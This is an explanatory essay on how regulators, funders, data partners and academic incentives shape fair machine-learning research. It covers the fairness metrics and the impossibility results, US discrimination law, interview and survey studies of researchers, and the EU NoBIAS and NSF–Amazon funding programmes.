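# How regulators, funders and other outside actors shape fair AI research, and why their demands are hard to interpret

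## Fair AI research and the actors around it

Fair AI research is the study of how to detect, measure and reduce unfair treatment of people by machine-learning systems. Such systems learn statistical patterns from past cases and apply them to new ones. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use these systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a treatment or bail. If the past cases reflect discrimination, or if the data describe one group much better than another, the system can discriminate without anyone intending it. Researchers test systems for differences between groups, develop methods to reduce those differences, and argue about which differences are unfair.

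In the 1960s and 1970s, specialists in educational testing wrote down several fairness criteria that computer scientists later rediscovered. Fairness stayed a marginal topic in computer science until about 2015. European researchers interviewed for *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Fahimi, Russo and colleagues, 2024) remembered colleagues who cared about efficiency and scale and saw little point in fairness. The blogger mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), recalled leaving a job in 2011 to study such questions when, as far as the writer knew, nobody else was thinking about them.

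A one-day workshop at a large machine-learning conference in Montreal in December 2014 prompted that post. The organisers' case for holding it was already partly political. Their announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, cites a review of big data that President Obama had ordered that year and the concern it raised that decisions based on such data could have discriminatory effects.

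The next push came from journalists. In 2016 ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had flagged Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024) reviewed 1,570 papers from computer science and law and found a notable rise in work on criminal risk assessment in the years after that story. Work on hiring also rose after reports in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that favoured men. The timing suggests but doesn't prove that the stories caused these increases.

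The workshops grew into a full conference in 2018. It met at New York University's law school, and many of its committee chairs were law professors, according to the blog post _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_. In 2019 it joined the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists. *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (Shin, 2020) notes that in 2020 the organisers added tracks for law and the social sciences and took the present name, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). The 2026 programme chairs counted a record 985 submissions, 21% more than the year before, and accepted 325 (FAccT, 2026). Of the accepted papers, 115 gave evaluation as their main focus and only 32 gave system development and deployment. These figures cover only one venue, though, and much of the mathematical work goes to general machine-learning conferences.

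### Two measures and why they conflict

Researchers doing technical work on fairness usually start by choosing which number to make equal between groups. For example, a lender might be deciding on loan applications from two groups, A and B. Ŷ = 1 means the lender approves an applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group.

Demographic parity means equal selection rates. The lender approves the same share of each group:

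P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Equalised odds means equal error rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed it as a replacement for demographic parity. It compares only people whose outcomes are the same:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

The lender mistakenly refuses people who would repay at the same rate in both groups, and mistakenly approves people who would default at the same rate in both groups.

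Suppose groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants. In group A, 50 would repay, and in group B, 30 would. A lender with perfect foresight approves those 80 people. It makes no errors in either group, so equalised odds holds. But it has approved 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.6, which is under the 0.8 threshold that US enforcement agencies have traditionally used as a warning sign.

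The lender could reach parity by approving 40 people in each group. It would then have to turn away 10 people in group A who would repay, and lend to 10 people in group B who would default. The impact ratio would rise to 1, but the two groups' error rates would no longer be equal. The lender would refuse 20% of group A's good borrowers and none of group B's, and it would lend to about 14% of group B's defaulters and none of group A's.

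No informative predictor can satisfy both measures when the groups repay at different rates. Let t be the share of good borrowers whom the lender approves and f the share of defaulters whom it approves. If each share is the same in both groups, as equalised odds requires, the gap between the two selection rates is (t − f) × (0.5 − 0.3), where 0.5 and 0.3 are the groups' repayment rates. This gap is zero only when t = f, which means the lender approves good borrowers and defaulters at the same rate and its predictions are useless.

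Hardt and colleagues thought demographic parity was a poor definition of fairness because it rules out the perfect predictor. They added, following earlier work, that a lender could satisfy it while choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Equalised odds also has a weakness, because it takes the outcome as given. If people in group B default more often because employers have shut them out of well-paid work, a lender can satisfy equalised odds and still pass that disadvantage on. Hardt and colleagues proved a related limit: no test that uses only group, prediction and outcome can distinguish between certain situations where the disparity arose in different ways, even if intuitions about what is fair differ between them.

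A third requirement, calibration, adds another conflict. A score is calibrated if, in each group, about 30% of people with a score of 30% repay, and so on for other scores. A calibrated score can give good borrowers the same average score in both groups, and defaulters the same average score in both groups, only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning equal shares of people who would repay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

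The lending example shows why. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of good borrowers, and assume that both averages are the same across groups. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal the share who repay, so 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 for group A and 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3 for group B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the scores predict every borrower's outcome perfectly.

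Lenders and courts can't predict outcomes perfectly, which largely explains the argument over COMPAS. Critics pointed to its unequal errors, defenders pointed to its calibration, and both were factually correct. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software. Even a score that only approximately meets all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend which condition to give up. Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Incompatibility*, built a method that adjusts scores towards a weighted compromise between the three. The method is useful, but somebody still has to choose the weights, and that choice depends on who should bear the harm from mistakes and how far a lender is responsible for disadvantages it did not create. Calculation cannot settle these questions, and computer scientists have no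 special authority over them. People outside the laboratory therefore have a large say in what a "fair" system is, whether they state it in a rule or leave researchers to guess.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law has shaped the vocabulary of fair AI research more than any other country's law. It recognizes two main kinds of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration* (2025) gives the example of an employer who announces that he doesn't like women in the workplace and will hire a man. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, even if no one intended to discriminate.

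The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) illustrates disparate impact with a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall. Applicants first show that the rule excludes far more women than men. The employer must then justify the rule, perhaps by arguing that workers must reach the top shelves. Even if that argument succeeds, the applicants can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative, such as a step stool, would work.

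Regulators helped create this second idea. Congress banned discrimination in the civil rights statutes of the 1960s without specifying whether the ban covered neutral rules with unequal effects. Federal agencies decided that it did, according to *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works*, an account by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an advocacy group. The Supreme Court accepted the idea for employment in 1971, and Congress wrote it into employment law twenty years later.

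Neither idea translates directly into a fairness measure. An impact ratio of 0.6 is evidence of disparate impact, but a statistical gap is only the first step in a case. The lender in the example would answer that it approved exactly the people who would repay. The two ideas can also conflict. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because of their racial impact, and a group of mostly white firefighters sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them because the city had discarded the results on grounds of race without strong evidence that the exam was unjustified. An engineer who sets a different approval threshold for each group to equalise error rates may face the same difficulty. Zehlike and colleagues write that the law generally prohibits discrimination without explicitly favouring one metric.

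The legal position is also changing. The Federal Trade Commission joined other US agencies in ending disparate-impact enforcement in August 2026, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Two organisations sued in October over weakened lending rules, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

### Two approaches to the research

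Researchers have responded to this in two broad ways. The computational approach treats fairness as a property to define, measure and optimise mathematically. The socially oriented and interdisciplinary approach, which Fahimi and colleagues shorten to SOI, brings in social science, law, policy or affected people and studies the setting as well as the model. People often call such work "socio-technical", a term with several meanings. The boundary between the two approaches is blurry, and some prominent computer scientists are among the sharpest critics of the computational approach.

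There is a good case for mathematical rigour, because others can check a claim stated as a formula. Measures of the kind Hardt and colleagues study need only each person's group, decision and outcome, so an outsider can test a company's secret scoring system without seeing inside it. Hardt and colleagues also show how to adjust an existing predictor to satisfy equalised odds without retraining it, with the smallest loss of accuracy that such an adjustment allows. The computational approach also produced the impossibility theorem. Without it, campaigners and vendors could have kept promising calibrated scores with equal error rates, and nobody would have known why they couldn't deliver them.

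The case for SOI work is that a model's statistics may reveal little about what happens to people. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and co-author of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, makes this argument in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He asks whether jailing people before trial based on a COMPAS score would be just even if the racial disparity vanished. He also cites research on Kentucky, where the introduction of risk scores helped white defendants more than Black ones because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. An audit of the scores alone would miss a cause like this.

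Another of Narayanan's examples is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but there is no independent evidence that the products predict job performance. One video-interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. This supports Narayanan's complaint that bias audits can distract from whether a tool works at all. But the testers used a rather elegant technical test, changing one feature of a video and comparing the scores, so the example also shows that technical methods can be useful.

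Narayanan concludes that the fairness movement has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm. This is best read as the judgement of a well-informed former insider, since he bases it on a selection of mostly American cases and grants exceptions, including changes Facebook made to its ad targeting. He calls for more measurement of things such as the cost of appeals or the value people place on liberty. He disagrees with the computational approach mainly about whether to study the model or the whole institution that uses it.

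Most research on fair AI treats fairness as much the same problem in every domain. Lenders and Oloo found that only 12% of papers in 2016 focused on a specific domain, such as health or employment, rising to 28% by 2023. Legal scholars were much more likely than computer scientists to write such papers. Lenders and Oloo sorted papers by title and abstract, so the figures are approximate.

### The actors outside the laboratory

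The wider research community is the outside influence closest to a laboratory. Its members review papers, run conferences and decide what counts as a contribution. FAccT now invites work from fields ranging from statistics to philosophy, while other venues mainly seek computational results.

Data-supplying partners are the banks, insurers, credit agencies, hospitals and police forces that hold records about people. Researchers need those records to study real decisions, but the partners have their own budgets and legal worries. Funders pay for staff and time, usually through projects lasting a few years. The European Union is both a regulator and an important funder of European laboratories.

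Regulators write or enforce the rules that firms must follow, so they affect which fairness problems firms will pay to solve. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, turn broad aims into technical specifications. Civil society includes civil rights organisations, consumer groups and journalists, who expose harms, lobby and sometimes sue.

Affected people are the applicants, defendants and patients the systems score. In the lending example, they include the 10 good borrowers the lender refuses and the 10 people who take on loans they can't repay. They rarely deal with a laboratory themselves. In the projects Fahimi and colleagues heard about, civil society organisations mostly spoke for them.

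## How outside demands decide which fairness problems can be researched

A bank, a regulator and a civil rights group may all want fairer lending software, but to study the problem, a computer scientist also needs funding, loan records, colleagues with the right skills and a conference willing to publish the result. If any of these is missing, the problem usually goes unstudied, however many people think it is important.

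The sociologist Joan Fujimura proposed a theory in 1987, after fieldwork among cancer researchers, of what makes a research problem "doable". It involves three levels of work. The experiment is a set of tasks, such as preparing samples or training a model. The laboratory is where people do those tasks, including its staff, equipment and budget. The social world is all the groups with a stake in the problem, along with their activities and requirements. A problem becomes doable when the three levels fit together, meaning that the laboratory can run the experiment and the social world will support it and accept the result.

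Sociologists call the work of making them fit articulation work. It includes planning, applying for money, finding staff, coordinating people and rearranging things when plans fail. Sociologists distinguish it from production work, which is the experimenting, analysing and thinking that most people picture as science.

Fahimi and colleagues, who brought the theory to fair AI, give the example of a doctoral student who wants to run a user study of a tool that explains a model's decisions. The student has to learn user research, design the study, recruit participants, and find a recorder and transcription software. A supervisor and the outside expert who will host the work have to agree, and other computer scientists have to accept user studies as valid evidence. If the host sees no value in the study or the supervisor has no time for it, the student has to do far more persuading and may never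 get to run it.

Fujimura found that researchers have less articulation work when they have spare resources, such as money, time, equipment and skills, and when labour is clearly divided, so that people don't have to negotiate over who does what. Uncertainty adds to the work because researchers who can't plan have to keep reorganising.

A whole field can shift towards problems that need less of this effort. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), Fujimura traced how American cancer research turned to genes. Molecular biologists and tumour virologists offered other scientists both a theory, that certain normal genes can turn into cancer genes, and standard tools for testing it. Separating pieces of DNA by size had once required "golden hands" at a centrifuge, and few researchers tried. Such experiments multiplied when manufacturers began selling standard equipment.

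The package's promoters proposed questions that the new tools could answer, that existing laboratories could afford to take on, and that would satisfy important audiences. The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 cancer-gene projects in 1983 and 648 in 1987. It only created the category in 1983, so some of that growth may reflect better labelling. Scientists also had good reason to prefer problems that promised quick progress. A tumour virologist told Fujimura that funders would refuse anyone who warned them not to expect progress within five years.

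### Ten computer scientists and the people they answered to

Fahimi and colleagues suspected that the gap between computational and SOI research had a similar cause. Computer scientists might neglect SOI work because they couldn't organise it, not only because they disagreed with it. In 2022, the team interviewed ten of the 20 researchers they had approached from the directory of an EU-funded project on fair AI, for 60 to 90 minutes each. All ten had doctorates in computer science and had led at least one research project. Seven were full professors and eight were men. They worked in Germany, the UK, Greece, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, and published mainly at computer science conferences. Most were collaborators on the EU project.

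Three outside actors stood out in their accounts: the computer science community, the partners on their projects, and regulators.

The computer science community's early indifference to fairness had been an obstacle. A researcher at a German laboratory recalled searching the web for "fair analytics" and finding only a job fair for analysts. A professor in the Netherlands had spent several years trying to persuade colleagues that the subject mattered, though he said the mismatch "does not hurt anymore". By the time of the study, one early contributor's first fairness paper had more than 1,000 citations and another's early paper more than 4,000. Researchers may exaggerate their early isolation in hindsight, but *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) supports these accounts. It described a field that had grown from a "trickle of papers" each year to a major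 part of machine learning, with most of the growth in the previous two years.

The project partners that researchers mentioned most often were banks, credit agencies and insurers. These partners supplied data, money and practical problems to study, and the researchers were proud of doing what they called "real-world" research with them. But the partners also limited the research. A professor in Italy described a credit-scoring project with a bank in which his team could have built separate models for default within six months, a year and so on, so that each user could choose a period. The team dropped the idea because the bank's budget didn't cover building and maintaining several models.

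Researchers disagreed about whether the partners cared about fairness. One in Greece saw a real change, saying that ethics had once been "an afterthought and a necessary evil" but was now the first thing to consider. Others thought companies mainly wanted to look responsible and gain an advantage over competitors.

Much of the companies' interest in fairness seems to have come from laws that existed or that they expected. The professor in Italy said his partner company became interested in fairness techniques because of the rules, and compared this with privacy twenty years earlier, when "nobody cared about privacy issues until the regulations came out". The professor in the Netherlands had worked with an insurer that wanted to be ready if legislation came, and even to "steer the discussion" beforehand, though it didn't necessarily think its existing models were unfair.

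The researchers had little direct contact with regulators, apart from the EU as a funder, but most expected regulation to help their work. The researcher at the German laboratory wanted "some common ground where you can stand on, and these are standards". The professor in Italy suggested that bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization should audit the development of AI. He also wanted people harmed by AI systems to be able to report their cases and receive compensation. Fahimi and colleagues interpret the wish for standards as partly a wish for guidance on how to make fairness doable, though they doubt standards would be the best remedy.

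The study concludes that most of these outside actors were moving towards SOI research without making clear what doing it meant. This finding matters most for the question of unclear demands, but it has less evidence behind it than the rest of the study. The closest supporting quotation, "everyone has a different understanding of what is fair and what is not", is about fairness in general, not SOI methods. None of the published quotations describes a particular request for SOI work that a laboratory tried and failed to interpret.

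The companies in these stories also don't seem much like advocates of SOI research. They wanted to comply with the law or help write it, and Fahimi and colleagues accept that neither aim matches what SOI researchers hope for. A more cautious reading is that the researchers faced several audiences that wanted different things, and had to guess how much social research each would welcome or fund.

### How laboratory life favours metrics and datasets

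Within the laboratory, researchers were more concerned with immediate needs such as funding and jobs. Projects typically lasted three to five years, and senior researchers spent much of that time looking for the next one. A professor in Germany said, "So the projects are just a funding tool, right?" A professor in the UK said his fairness projects mattered partly because they secured his students' jobs.

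Existing staff also shaped the questions. Another professor in Germany described sitting down with "the configuration of people that is somehow given because they are there" and working out what they could do together. A group of machine-learning specialists will probably come up with a machine-learning question. She also saw a conflict between keeping a laboratory's existing staff employed, which leaves few openings for anyone new, and making research teams more diverse, as people who work on fair AI often recommend.

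When projects ran short of time, work with people outside the laboratory was the easiest to drop. The researcher in Greece said that projects typically ended before real users had tried the software, and he couldn't think of one of his own in which they had.

Publishing had a similar effect. The professor in the UK explained that a researcher usually becomes interested in an area, writes a first paper and then gets funding. The first paper shows that the problem is doable, so this sequence favours problems that somebody can start on with little money. Several participants disliked the flood of papers that followed, but they added to it because they had to publish to keep their careers going. The professor in the Netherlands complained that when a topic becomes fashionable, many people "aim to publish rather than to do something useful".

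Metrics and datasets fitted these conditions well. Early contributors had won over sceptical colleagues by training a model on a biased dataset and showing the results. Researchers later collected fairness metrics and correction methods into software toolkits that inexperienced company staff could use. This resembles what happened with the cancer genes. A laboratory can compute a metric on data it already has, and other scientists can compare the result with earlier ones. A bank can ask for the metric by name and show the number to a regulator. SOI research has no method that moves so easily between laboratories and companies. Interviews with people refused a bank loan may reveal more than a metric, but another laboratory can't download the method and run it.

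The danger is that people come to treat whatever the metrics leave out as if it weren't unfair.

One participant, a professor in Belgium and an early contributor to the field, thought computer scientists should keep to this narrower task. In his view, fair AI research should concentrate on accuracy and on correcting the "distorted vision" in the data, and should answer computational and statistical questions but leave "political" ones alone. Others in the field have published similar views. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) describes the aim of machine-learning research as providing the computational means to deal with discrimination, without judging what is fair. Experts in law and social science would help establish the general principles.

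A clear division of labour has some merit, since Fujimura found that it is one of two things that make research easier. But it is hard to call data distorted without some idea of what undistorted data would look like. If a bank's records show that women repaid less often than men, an engineer has to decide whether to correct for harsher loan terms in the past, for lower pay or only for mistakes in the records.

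The arrangement also depends on somebody else supplying the principles. In 2022 the companies were waiting for legislators to do this, and the researchers were hoping for standards.

### Ethnographies lasting days and colleagues as users

Even researchers who were sceptical of SOI work did a little of it, usually in a reduced form. Sociologists call this tinkering, meaning that scientists change a method or goal to suit local constraints so that the work can go on.

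The professor in the Netherlands had his doctoral students carry out what he called "short ethnographic studies" at partner organisations. Ethnographers normally spend a long time with a group, get to know its work well and follow strict routines for questioning their own assumptions. These students spent several days on site and had no formal training. The researcher at the German laboratory wanted to learn how users would perceive a system his group was designing. Recruiting users would have meant working out a sampling strategy, contacting people and arranging interviews, so he asked his colleagues to stand in for them.

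The short visits are easier to defend than the use of colleagues as stand-ins for users. A student who spends three days in an insurer's office may at least learn who uses a risk score and what they do when they disagree with it. That helps in planning a study, although an untrained visitor can easily mistake what staff say they do for what they do. Colleagues tell a designer very little about how users will see a system, because they understand how such software works and probably won't be subject to its decisions.

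Some participants went further. The researcher in Greece had worked on a project whose partners included organisations representing disabled users. Another professor in the UK said he had to negotiate his working conditions to make room for collaborations with social scientists. A professor in Germany wanted the field to return to basic questions, such as whether datasets should record gender as only male or female, and to stop treating fairness as "just another machine learning problem". Their seniority gave them some freedom to act on these views.

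### How much weight ten interviews can bear

Fahimi and colleagues warn that they can't generalise from such a small group. Half of the people they approached did not take part, and most of those who did belonged to one project network. Some of the interviewers' team worked on the same project and had noticed how much computer science dominated its results, which was one reason for the study. That experience probably helped them ask good questions, but it also gave them an idea of the answer beforehand.

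The study's account of what outside actors wanted comes entirely from computer scientists, because the researchers interviewed no companies, regulators, social scientists or affected people.

The accounts are also retrospective, and Fahimi and colleagues acknowledge that people tidy up their reasons afterwards. This is a problem for their argument because "we ran out of time" is a more comfortable explanation for a missing user study than "we weren't very interested". If some participants chose the comfortable version, the study overstates the role of organisation relative to belief.

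The EU's AI Act was still a proposal in 2022 and became law in 2024. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how companies behave when they expect a law, but they can't show what companies ask of researchers once they have to obey it.

Fahimi recommends watching such work as it happens, and did so herself at a credit-scoring company between October 2021 and January 2023. The company had removed gender from the data behind its scores in 2016. Fahimi reports in *(Un)Folding Algorithmic Fairness. Gender as Absent Presence in Credit Scoring* that staff then struggled to understand how gender and the scoring algorithm were still related. The staff had a strong practical interest in the question and full access to the system, so academic researchers aren't the only people who find it difficult to know what fairness requires.

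### Later studies of the same obstacles

The best later check is *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), which covers a larger and broader group. It surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research that collects data directly from people, through interviews, experiments or fieldwork. Researchers in every discipline compared said they would value doing more of this research than they currently did.

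Respondents rated how much various barriers had affected them, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time had the highest average rating, at 2.6, followed by lack of funding, at 2.3. One interviewee had lost a major grant and couldn't run a study that would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that computational work costs under $1,000 per paper. These findings fit Fahimi and colleagues' account.

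Other survey results fit the organisational explanation less well. Researchers with a technical background saw less advantage than sociotechnical researchers in studying people, even when Bo and colleagues asked them only which methods would be useful for a given risk. They also reported more difficulty from uncertainty about methods (1.9, against 0.9 for sociotechnical researchers) and from a preference for existing datasets (1.7 against 0.7). More time and money alone would not remove these differences. Fahimi and colleagues never claimed that organisation explained everything, but the survey suggests that taste and training matter more than their interviews imply.

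Respondents also gave low ratings to the effects on their publications (1.0) and careers (0.9), which seems to contradict what the ten computer scientists said about pressure to publish. The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because a researcher with three papers to finish might well blame a lack of time, rather than pressure to publish, for not running a user study.

The pressure may also fall mainly on junior researchers, whom Fahimi and colleagues didn't interview. In *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025), one interviewee described doctoral students who may spend months on engineering to get a system into use while their peers publish three papers a year. Another, early in their career, had disguised fieldwork as an "applications" section to improve a paper's chances of acceptance. A doctoral student told Bo and colleagues of a plan to "shoehorn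 in" the important questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

Neither of these studies is specifically about fairness. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI, and their interview volunteers were probably already interested in research with human subjects. Bo and colleagues call the worst kind of tinkering "human-washing", which means including people in a study superficially so that the study appears valid. A user test on colleagues would qualify if researchers presented it as evidence about users.

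In a more encouraging case, two of Fahimi's co-authors, Mayra Russo and Kristen Scott, joined a working group whose members interviewed practitioners and supported each other in doing it. The group's reflection, *Bridging Research and Practice Through Conversation* (2024), reports that the experience "genuinely shifted our perspectives" on research into social issues. The members were enthusiasts judging their own project, so their account is weak evidence of what reluctant researchers would do. But it suggests that colleagues can share some of the articulation work that is too much for one person alone.

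### When outside actors disagree or differ in power

Fahimi and colleagues also criticize Fujimura for concentrating on how a laboratory aligns itself with the social world and paying much less attention to what happens when the actors in that world disagree or don't know what they want. A fairness researcher may have to satisfy a bank that wants one cheap model, reviewers who want a new algorithm and a funder who wants social scientists involved. Fahimi and colleagues add that these actors have unequal power, and that the theory needs to better explain how some influence research more than others.

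This criticism is a little unfair to Fujimura, whose 1988 article describes research as the product of "conflict, struggle, and negotiations" between groups and explains how molecular biologists imposed their definition of cancer on much of the field. The criticism is stronger if it concerns the kind of case she chose, one in which some groups won. A large part of the cancer world came to agree on a package, and after that a laboratory could tell what its audiences would reward. In fair AI, the metrics have had that kind of success among computer scientists and companies, but the wider argument about what fairness requires continues.

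A study of criminology supports the point about power. Larregue (2017), in *The long hard road to the doability of interdisciplinary research projects*, studied criminologists who wanted to bring biology into their work. Behaviour geneticists were willing to share data with them, so they mostly studied genes and neglected neuroscience, which was more expensive. But the geneticists limited what they shared, so the criminologists couldn't use the most advanced research designs. Fairness researchers who depend on a bank for loan records are in much the same position.

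Outside actors can also change to suit a model. For *Risk, Data, Alignment*, Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026) spent nine months studying credit scoring in Kenya, drawing on both Fujimura and Fahimi. They argue that alignment works both ways, with developers adapting models to the world and lenders pressing the world to fit the models. They studied companies, not academic laboratories, but the point applies to any research that relies on such companies for data.

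Mwesigwa and colleagues describe how the Kenyan government influenced credit scoring for the Hustler Fund, a loan scheme it launched in 2022. Existing credit scores excluded most of the population, and the government wanted these people to have loans. A manager at a telecoms company told the researchers that the fund's scoring model therefore ignored signals that other lenders relied on, including gambling and the amount of money passing through an account. The president announced that the fund would not report defaulters to credit bureaus. The manager put repayment at well below 40%, compared with about 60% for mobile loans generally, and said the businesses involved had treated the scheme as a political promise.

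Ordinary borrowers had no such influence. One start-up treated several people borrowing on the same phone as a sign of risk. Sharing a phone is common among people in rural areas and poorer people in cities, the customers these companies said they wanted to include.

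## How funders and data-supplying partners select the questions

Funders influence research earlier than most other outside actors because they decide which proposals become projects. A funder starts with a policy goal and publishes a call describing the work it will pay for. Researchers respond by assembling a consortium of partners and dividing their plan into work packages, each with deliverables (the reports, software or data the team owes the funder). Papers follow, often years later. A broad social aim such as preventing discrimination can narrow to a technical task at any of these steps, and this happened at different steps in three programmes from the EU, the US and the UK.

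### The EU's NoBIAS network

NoBIAS ("Artificial Intelligence without Bias") trained 15 doctoral students across Europe between January 2020 and June 2024. The EU covered the whole budget of €3,994,775, according to the *NoBIAS* page of the University of Pisa, one of the partners.

The 2019 call behind the project mentions neither AI nor fairness. Applicants chose their topics "in a fully bottom-up manner", according to the European Commission's *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2018-2020* (2018). The Commission had €470 million for that year's training networks and wanted researchers to be "creative, entrepreneurial and innovative", to be able to turn their ideas "into products and services for economic and social benefit", and to have "meaningful exposure" to work outside universities. It noted that 80% of high-quality proposals to the wider scheme had gone unfunded for lack of money, so applicants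 had good reason to recruit companies and promise something usable.

The applicants therefore chose fairness themselves, and they also made it a technical problem. Their objective, stated in *Fair algorithms for artificial intelligence*, an entry in the EU's public database of research projects, CORDIS, was to "understand legal, social and technical challenges of bias" and "counter them by developing fairness-aware algorithms". They also planned to explain the results of AI systems and document where data came from. The plan had no obvious place for other remedies that a legal or social problem might need, such as a better appeals process or not using an algorithm at all. L3S, the research centre in Hannover that coordinated the network, advertised researchers who could reconcile "business opportunities worth billions of Euro" with legal and social norms.

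The work packages reinforced this narrowing. The team divided its research into bias in data, algorithms and results, which correspond to stages in building and running a model. It wanted the students' skills to be "well-aligned with business value creation", according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the first two years.

This division shaped who was hired. NoBIAS's *PhD Projects* lists posts such as "Bias mitigation in classification methods" and "Documenting Bias in Data through ontologies", and a sociologist would have struggled to get either. Twelve of the students had a background in computer science and two were legal scholars. The only one in science and technology studies was Miriam Fahimi, whom the University of Klagenfurt profiles in *Fair algorithms*. She later led the interviews with ten computer scientists.

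GESIS, a German social science institute, hosted a doctoral project on "Bias mitigation in ranking methods". Antonio Ferrara took it up and published a method for correcting bias in rankings built from comparisons between pairs of items. The resulting thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), describes modern AI as "complex socio-technical architectures", but its answers are mostly statistical. One addresses a problem that arises when auditors divide people by race, gender and age at once. The groups become so small that a gap in selection rates may be noise, and an auditor who compares it with a fixed threshold will raise false alarms. Ferrara's method uses one statistical test for large groups and another for small ones, and identifies groups too small to support any conclusion.

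This work is useful and could benefit an applicant from a small minority. The drawback of the technical framing is easier to see across the whole network than in any one thesis, because funding twelve good computer science projects leaves little money for anything else.

The project's leaders seem to have valued the other disciplines mainly for what they contributed to software. Wolfgang Nejdl, the coordinator, said in CORDIS's *Fairness awareness training helps researchers reduce AI bias* that a computer science student could build on legal or social knowledge and "then invent a new tool or method". The project manager, Gourab Kumar Patro, gave the example of a student working on the law who concluded that a team could collect information about race if it used the information only to reduce bias in an algorithm and never to select people. The engineers could then improve their algorithms.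 Working together helped them, but the student was answering the engineers' question.

The students didn't all accept this arrangement. Kristen Scott co-wrote *Time to Question if We Should*, a paper on software for public employment offices, which NoBIAS's *Publications* lists among much more technical work. *Policy advice and best practices on bias and fairness in AI*, the network's policy paper, criticises the field for sometimes reducing fairness to the "numeric optimization of some fairness metric" (Alvarez, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues). All but one of its 15 authors were students or former students of the network. The proposal seems to have constrained the network's hiring and deliverables more than the views its members formed.

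Progress reports also narrowed the research, because they reward what a project can count. By the end of 2021, NoBIAS had reported seven papers, 29 events attended and 267 social media followers. The funder's later summary adds what the students learned and Patro's example. Neither the reported figures nor the summary shows whether any loan or job applicant received a fairer decision, which would have been hard for a training network to measure.

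### The US programme with Amazon

In 2019 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government research funder, started a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon. Each planned to commit up to $10 million over three years, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness in Artificial Intelligence*. The first call, from NSF (2019), offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects.

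This programme's call for proposals narrowed the range of research questions. The policy goal was "trustworthy AI systems that are readily accepted and deployed", which already favours research on improving a system over research on whether anyone should use it. Every project had to "show computational innovation". Applicants had to describe "fundamental computer science research" as their central focus, and could add other disciplines "as needed and appropriate to the scope of the work". They also had to specify the "measures or metrics" they would use for evaluation. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked a required section, and asked reviewers to judge how well each proposal met the same aims.

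The last call, from NSF (2021), added sociology and economics to the list of relevant disciplines and stated that fairness "may be considered a socio-technical challenge". It acknowledged that different metrics can lead to different conclusions, and that choosing one "goes beyond the technology domain". But NSF also tightened its requirement for the project's leader, who in 2019 "is expected to bring computer science expertise" and in 2021 "must bring" it. A sociologist without that expertise could join a study of how judges use risk scores but couldn't lead it.

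NSF also said the views of policymakers, resource managers, business leaders, product developers, the justice system and government representatives should inform the choice of metric. The list doesn't include defendants, borrowers or patients, although the call invites research on participatory design, in which users help design a system.

NSF was open about this, stating in both calls that it would support "computational research". A funder can reasonably run a programme for computer scientists if other programmes pay for research in other fields. But if the funder describes a social problem at length in a call and then judges proposals mainly on their computing, applicants from other fields have to work out which part reflects its priorities.

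The 2021 call led to 13 awards worth up to $9.5 million, which NSF announced in 2022. Some titles are abstract, such as "Advancing Optimization for Threshold-Agnostic Fair AI Systems", but seven of the 13 name a particular use, including intensive care, graduate admissions and risk scores in juvenile justice. That is a much larger proportion than the 28% of fairness papers that Lenders and Oloo found focusing on a specific domain in 2023. The comparison is rough, because there are only 13 awards and a grant title isn't a paper. Still, both calls required applicants to explain how they would embed their work "in real systems", and this clear demand may have had an effect.

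The announcement mentions social scientists on the awarded teams but doesn't give their number or tasks. NSF's list of awards leaves out Amazon's share, according to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, so outsiders can't find the programme's total cost by adding up the awards.

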